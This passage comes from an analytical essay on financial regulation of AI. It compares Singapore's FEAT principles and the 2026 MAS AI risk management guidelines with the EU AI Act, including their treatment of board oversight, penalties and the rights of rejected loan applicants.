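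The proposal fits Hardoon's sixth step quite well, because a duty to take reasonable steps can carry a penalty and still let the manager choose the method. The main disagreement is that Buckley and colleagues want mandatory due diligence and, in many cases, new committees, while Hardoon wants firms to use their existing committees. Singapore's version also stops short of what Buckley and colleagues recommend, because MAS issued it only as guidelines.

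Buckley and colleagues acknowledge that a heavy burden of individual responsibility could drive good managers away from AI and leave the jobs to less thoughtful people. They suggest combining individual responsibility with some collective duties, because it could also make executives less inclined to watch one another.

They also acknowledge that to punish a firm or its staff, a regulator usually has to prove negligence or ill intent, which is harder when the regulator cannot establish how the AI works. A duty of due diligence partly avoids this problem, because the regulator can ask whether the manager made the required checks without first working out what happened inside the model. But a manager with complete records may then escape blame even if customers were harmed.

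### Can a board challenge a model it does not understand?

Hardoon's argument and the academics' both depend on a firm's leaders being able to exercise control. Three partners at the advisory firm Grant Thornton UK question this in International Banker's *Approving AI Is the Easy Part. Can Financial-Services Boards Challenge It?* (2026). They write that boards are increasingly accountable for systems that directors "may never fully understand" and often cannot control. Many of these systems belong to outside suppliers, so a board may be unable to inspect a model fully or have it changed.

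This is the partners' professional judgement, and they give no count of boards that failed to challenge a system, but older evidence supports their concern. Buckley and colleagues write that before the 2008 financial crisis, senior managers found it difficult to understand the true risks of complex financial products and had little incentive to stop selling them while they were profitable. They also cite the Australian bank Westpac, where fairly innocuous-looking software for sending money abroad allegedly led to 23 million breaches of anti-money-laundering rules. If directors can miss such problems in conventional software, they will probably find them harder to spot in AI.

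AI is also taking over work in which a person used to see each case. Hardoon described to Analyse Asia "fully autonomous agents" that correct errors in a bank's cash records, each with its own staff identity and email address. No director, and perhaps no manager, will check those corrections. Regulators seem to be adjusting to this. Alexander (2026) reported in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, considered overall accountability more important than having a person in the loop.

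The usual reply is that directors do not need to understand the mathematics. The Grant Thornton partners say a board should know which decisions a system influences, how much autonomy it has, what controls surround it and what would make a person intervene. If the firm bought the model, the board should also know where it came from, how the supplier announces changes and what happens if the service fails. The partners think existing British duties on firms and senior managers may be enough without new AI rules, and say that firms can outsource technology but "cannot outsource accountability". Hardoon similarly tells Frontier Enterprise that explainability in finance ultimately means being able "to identify, explain, and manage risk".

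This reply is right about what a board needs. A director can ask how many good borrowers a credit model rejects, and who has the authority to switch it off, without knowing how it computes a score. But the director then depends on someone lower down who understands the model and is willing to report bad news. Before 2008, the people who best understood the complex products were often the ones selling them. Hardoon's third step does little to address this, because an existing committee may be made up mostly of people who want the system to go ahead. Instead of creating a new committee, a bank could meet the concern by giving an existing one members who have no stake in the project but have the power to stop it.

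Even a well-informed board sees only its own firm. The Grant Thornton partners warn that if many firms rely on the same models, a single fault could affect all of them, or they could all react to the market in the same way. This could happen even if each board had checked its supplier carefully and judged the risk acceptable for its own bank. A regulator can ask every bank which models it uses and so find out how many depend on the same one.

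## The case for binding requirements and Singapore's guidelines of 2026

Advocates of binding requirements want regulators to be able to compel firms as well as ask them. The critics below wrote about AI ethics codes, employment law and credit scoring. They object to principles-based regulation in general and do not respond to Hardoon by name.

### Penalties

The Oxford ethicist Brent Mittelstadt reported in *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* (2019) that at least 84 initiatives had published high-level principles for AI. He doubted that these would work as well in AI as similar principles do in medicine. Doctors share an aim, the health of the patient, and have a long tradition of applying principles to cases. A doctor who ignores those principles can lose the right to practise, a penalty with no equivalent for a data scientist who builds a careless credit model.

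An experiment gives this some support. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018), Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill gave eleven ethical dilemmas to 63 students and 105 professional developers. Participants told to consider the ACM's code answered much like those who never saw it. But the dilemmas were hypothetical, and no supervisor was going to check the answers.

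The best reply rests on that difference. A bank needs a licence, and its supervisor can penalise it without prosecuting anyone. After DBS's digital banking services failed repeatedly, MAS made the bank hold more capital in 2023 and later barred it from buying new businesses for six months. However, MAS also had a binding rule limiting unplanned downtime in a bank's critical systems to four hours in any twelve months. The case shows that MAS can penalise a bank that performs badly, but not that it would do so over a principle as loose as the one on justifying the use of personal attributes.

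### Who decides what the words mean

Making a principle binding does not settle what it means. The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied this problem in *Working Law* (2016). The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but left the term largely undefined. Employers responded by writing policies and setting up compliance offices and complaint procedures. Edelman found that judges increasingly took these structures as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether they worked, so employers helped to decide what the law required of them.

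A bank could do the same with fairness in lending. It could show MAS a fairness policy, a review committee and answers to all the Veritas questions, and MAS might be satisfied even if nobody had looked at which applicants the bank was refusing.

A regulator can prevent this by insisting on its own reading. Britain's Financial Services Authority, once the best-known champion of principles-based regulation, made Citigroup pay nearly £14 million in 2005 over a sudden burst of government bond trading. It relied on two general principles, which required firms to act with due skill and care and to control their business properly. The authority could decide what "due care" meant because its principles were binding, so the example helps principles-based regulation in general more than it helps FEAT. The authority's chief executive, Hector Sants, conceded in 2009, after the financial crisis, that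 the approach does not work with people who have no principles.

Financial firms themselves find the vagueness awkward. ASIFMA (2026), a trade association with about 150 members in Asian finance, asked MAS for a clearer definition of "protected attributes" in Singapore and for guidance on how to handle proxies for them and how much fairness testing to do. More than seven years after MAS published FEAT, firms were still asking what some of the central terms meant.

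### What a rejected applicant can do

In the earlier example, a bank refused a self-employed woman a loan because its model misread her income. Under FEAT, she should have a way to appeal, but she has no right that a court would enforce. The law professors Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale argued in *The Scored Society* (2014) that people need such rights. They wanted regulators to test scoring systems for fairness and accuracy, and individuals to have a meaningful chance to challenge a score that harms them.

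European data protection law already gives people part of this. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision, subject to the legal safeguards on such decisions, if a lender relies heavily on it. In a 2025 case, a mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing ten euros a month. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the credit assessment had used personal data, and that a complex formula was not enough.

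The Austrian case also shows the weakness of relying on individuals to bring claims. Few people will go to court over ten euros a month, and those who win an explanation may still not get the contract. A supervisor with access to the loan book can see that a model refuses a whole group too often, which a single applicant cannot. This is a good reason to keep supervision, but supervision does not replace a remedy for the woman whose income the model got wrong.

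Singapore's government says existing law already covers many AI risks. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI, 2026) gave Parliament the example of the upcoming Workplace Fairness Act, which will apply to employers whether or not they use AI. The Act deals with employment, so it does not help borrowers.

### Principles first, specific rules later

In *From Principles to Rules*, Jonas Schuett and colleagues (2024) treat the choice between principles and rules as partly a matter of timing. Their subject is frontier AI developers (the companies that build the most capable general-purpose systems), not banks. They recommend that policymakers first require these companies to follow high-level principles, closely supervise how they do so, and quickly build up the regulator's expertise. They think the requirements should probably become more specific as knowledge grows.

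Their reasoning assumes that the risks are poorly understood and changing fast, that many safety practices are new, and that developers are best placed to improve them. When these assumptions hold, a detailed rule may require the wrong thing or soon go out of date.

The assumptions fit some uses of AI in banking better than others. Lenders have used statistical credit scores for decades, and regulators know much about how these scores go wrong. AI agents that move money by themselves are much newer. In finance, the argument would therefore favour fairly specific requirements for credit scoring now and broader principles for agents. It also differs from FEAT at the first stage, because Schuett and colleagues want the initial principles to be mandatory.

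### How Singapore's guidance grew

MAS has since moved towards more detail, but not towards penalties. In 2024 it reviewed how major banks were using AI, and on 5 December it published recommendations on managing the risks of AI models, according to Mondaq. Rahmat Lim's *MAS publishes information paper on AI model risk management* lists good practices that include assessing the risk of each use of AI, having independent people validate or review a system according to that risk, and monitoring it after launch.

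MAS then published draft guidelines for the whole financial sector on 13 November 2025. Under the proposal, as described in Hogan Lovells' *From principles to practice*, a firm would identify its uses of AI, list them in an inventory and rate the risk of each. The rating would depend on the harm a failure could cause, how complex the technology is, and how far the firm relies on it without human involvement. It would determine how strict the controls should be from the system's design to its retirement.

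Some of the controls were specific. A firm should document a model's development well enough for an outside reviewer to understand it and perhaps reproduce the model's results. If a supplier disclosed too little about a product, the firm should test the product further to compensate. According to ASIFMA's response, the draft also covered "kill switches" for shutting systems down and referred to particular types of computer chip.

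While MAS considered the responses, a consortium of 24 banks, insurers and other firms produced a toolkit to help firms carry out the proposals. MAS published it on 20 March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. The toolkit's main handbook contains 17 general recommendations, each with practical actions, and covers AI agents as well as older systems. Hogan Lovells says it builds on FEAT. MAS had divided the work with the industry similarly for life insurance in 2007.

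On 7 October 2026, MAS issued the final Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management, which apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI. Tan (2026), in *MAS issues AI risk management guidelines for Singapore finance sector*, reports that boards and senior managers should oversee AI risks with clear accountabilities and set a clear risk appetite. This partly fills the gap Hardoon left about who sets a bank's risk appetite. Firms should also manage risks throughout the AI life cycle and risks from other companies' AI, and may scale their efforts to the risk, according to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026).

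Firms should meet Sections 3 and 4 of the guidelines, on oversight and risk management systems, from 7 October 2027. They have until 7 October 2028 to meet Sections 5 and 6, on life cycle controls and on the staff and technology that AI requires.

The guidelines are not law. As with its other guidelines, MAS does not fine firms for departing from them, but doing so can worsen its assessment of a firm. Some descriptions make the guidelines sound binding. Digital Policy Alert lists their "requirements" as entering "into force", and Linklaters' *MAS Consults on New AI Risk Management Guidelines for Financial Institutions* describes detailed controls that firms "must adopt". Firms' existing legal duties, such as the limit on system downtime, apply to AI as they do to any other technology.

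The guidelines could become binding later. MDDI told Parliament in July 2026 that sector guidelines "may not be for compliance at the outset" but give agencies useful feedback for future policy, and it named the MAS guidelines as an example. This is close to the path Schuett and colleagues recommend, except that Singapore has started with non-binding guidelines.

### What the industry asked for

Tan reports that MAS said respondents had expressed "strong support" for a principles-based approach. However, two trade bodies did not support all of the draft in their responses. The Investment Company Institute (2026), which represents fund managers, called the proposals "detailed and relatively prescriptive". It thought existing rules that apply to any technology were enough, and warned that special rules for AI could deter managers from adopting useful tools.

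ASIFMA supported the overall framework but wanted many parts of it loosened:

- **Boards.** Directors should set the strategy and risk appetite, and leave the details to committees and managers.
- **Committees.** MAS had proposed a dedicated committee for firms with material AI risk. ASIFMA wanted firms to be free to use the committees they had, including global or regional ones.
- **Inventories.** Firms should keep full records only for higher-risk uses, because a complete entry for every tool would be a heavy burden.
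- **Risk ratings.** Complexity should matter less, since a simple model can do serious harm to customers and a complicated internal tool may do none.
- **Suppliers.** The guidelines should concentrate on AI that a firm buys, and not on AI that a supplier happens to use in providing some other service.

The request on committees is almost the same as Hardoon's 2025 advice that firms should extend their existing controls. His interview with Analyse Asia came out almost four months before the draft, so he was not responding to it. ASIFMA's point about complexity seems right for lending, since a simple scorecard that refuses good borrowers deserves closer attention than an elaborate system for sorting internal email.

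The clearest change is in the timing. MAS had proposed a single 12-month transition period. ASIFMA suggested a longer or phased one, with more time for difficult areas such as life cycle management, and the final version gives firms a second year for life cycle controls. MAS conceded less on suppliers. Firms will be accountable for AI used in the services they deliver, including AI that third parties develop, operate or provide, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026).

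ASIFMA asked for more detail in some areas, including checklists and templates, examples of what belongs in an inventory, and guidance on systems made of several AI agents. It also warned that prescriptive rules could quickly become obsolete. These positions are compatible if firms want instructions they can rely on without being bound by them, but MAS would then have to do most of the work of writing rules while having few means of enforcing them.

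### One credit model under three regimes

Suppose a bank buys a model that scores people applying for personal loans, and uses it in both Singapore and Ireland. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, and divides the duties for such a system between its supplier and the bank that uses it. The table compares the Act with the two Singapore documents. The details on testing and supplier checks in the middle column come from the 2025 draft.

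| | FEAT, 2018 | MAS guidelines, 2026 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who decides how risky the model is?** | The bank | The bank, using factors that MAS lists | The legislature |
| **What happens before use?** | A suitable internal authority approves it. | The bank lists it, rates its risk and tests it accordingly. | The supplier assesses whether it conforms to the Act. The bank assesses its effect on fundamental rights. |
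| **Who chooses the measure of fairness?** | The bank | The bank | The Act prescribes no measure. The supplier must examine the data for bias. |
| **Who answers for a bought model?** | The bank | The bank, which should also make up for gaps in the supplier's disclosures | The supplier and the bank, each for its own duties |
| **What can a rejected applicant get?** | An explanation on request and a channel for appeal, neither enforceable in court | No new legal right | A legal right to an explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision |
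| **What does a breach cost?** | No fine | No fine, but possibly a worse assessment by MAS | For breaches of the main duties, up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

The three are closer on fairness than the usual contrast between Singapore and the EU suggests. The EU does not choose between demographic parity and equal opportunity either, and the Act lets suppliers use sensitive data such as ethnic origin, under strict conditions, to detect and correct bias. European legislators thus accepted something like Hardoon's point about testing but still imposed binding duties.

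The bigger differences are in who classifies the model and what happens if the bank gets it wrong. In Singapore a bank could rate its loan model as low-risk and apply light controls until a supervisor objected, but a bank in Ireland doesn't have that choice. A loan applicant in Ireland also has a legal right to an explanation, while an applicant in Singapore depends on the bank following guidance.

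The EU's Act states many of its requirements in general terms, such as an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and relies on technical standards for the details. Those standards were late, which was a major reason the EU postponed the duties on credit scoring from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The new date is eight weeks after the first of Singapore's start dates and ten months before the second, so as of December 2026, FEAT is the only one of the three whose provisions for this model have started to apply.

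### Did FEAT work, or was it too thin?

MAS presents the guidelines as a continuation of its approach, which its chairman, Gan Kim Yong, called principles-based, according to Fintech News Singapore. Much in the guidelines fits Hardoon's argument. Firms decide how to meet the expectations according to the nature and scale of their AI use, and the bank in the example still chooses its own measure of fairness. The history also supports him to some extent. MAS let banks experiment under broad principles, looked at what the larger ones did, and recommended good practices to everyone else. Detailed rules written in 2018 would have predated the wide use of generative AI and AI agents.

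On the other reading, MAS added so much because FEAT had achieved too little. The draft was "more rigorous" than FEAT, according to Stephenson Harwood's *Understanding the MAS Consultation Paper on AI Risk Management for Financial Institutions* (2025). Hogan Lovells saw a shift from principles-based guidance towards expectations that supervisors can use in inspections. Linklaters said the proposals would probably require "major compliance uplift exercises", although it considered them less prescriptive than the EU's AI Act. Firms would have had less left to do if they had already built what they needed to justify their models under FEAT.

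New technology explains some of the additions, including those for AI agents, but not all of them. A bank needed a list of its models in 2018 as much as it does now, because it cannot justify a model that its managers do not know about. The second reading is more convincing for basic controls like this, but the first is stronger for the choice of fairness measure, since MAS had eight years to prescribe one and did not.

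For AI agents, MAS is again starting with voluntary guidance. It has worked with the industry on a framework that covers how a firm authorises an agent's actions, when a person steps in, and what the firm records. When asked whether the framework could become mandatory, MAS made no commitment, according to Fintech News Singapore. MAS plans to consult the industry in 2027 on what further guidance on agents would be useful.
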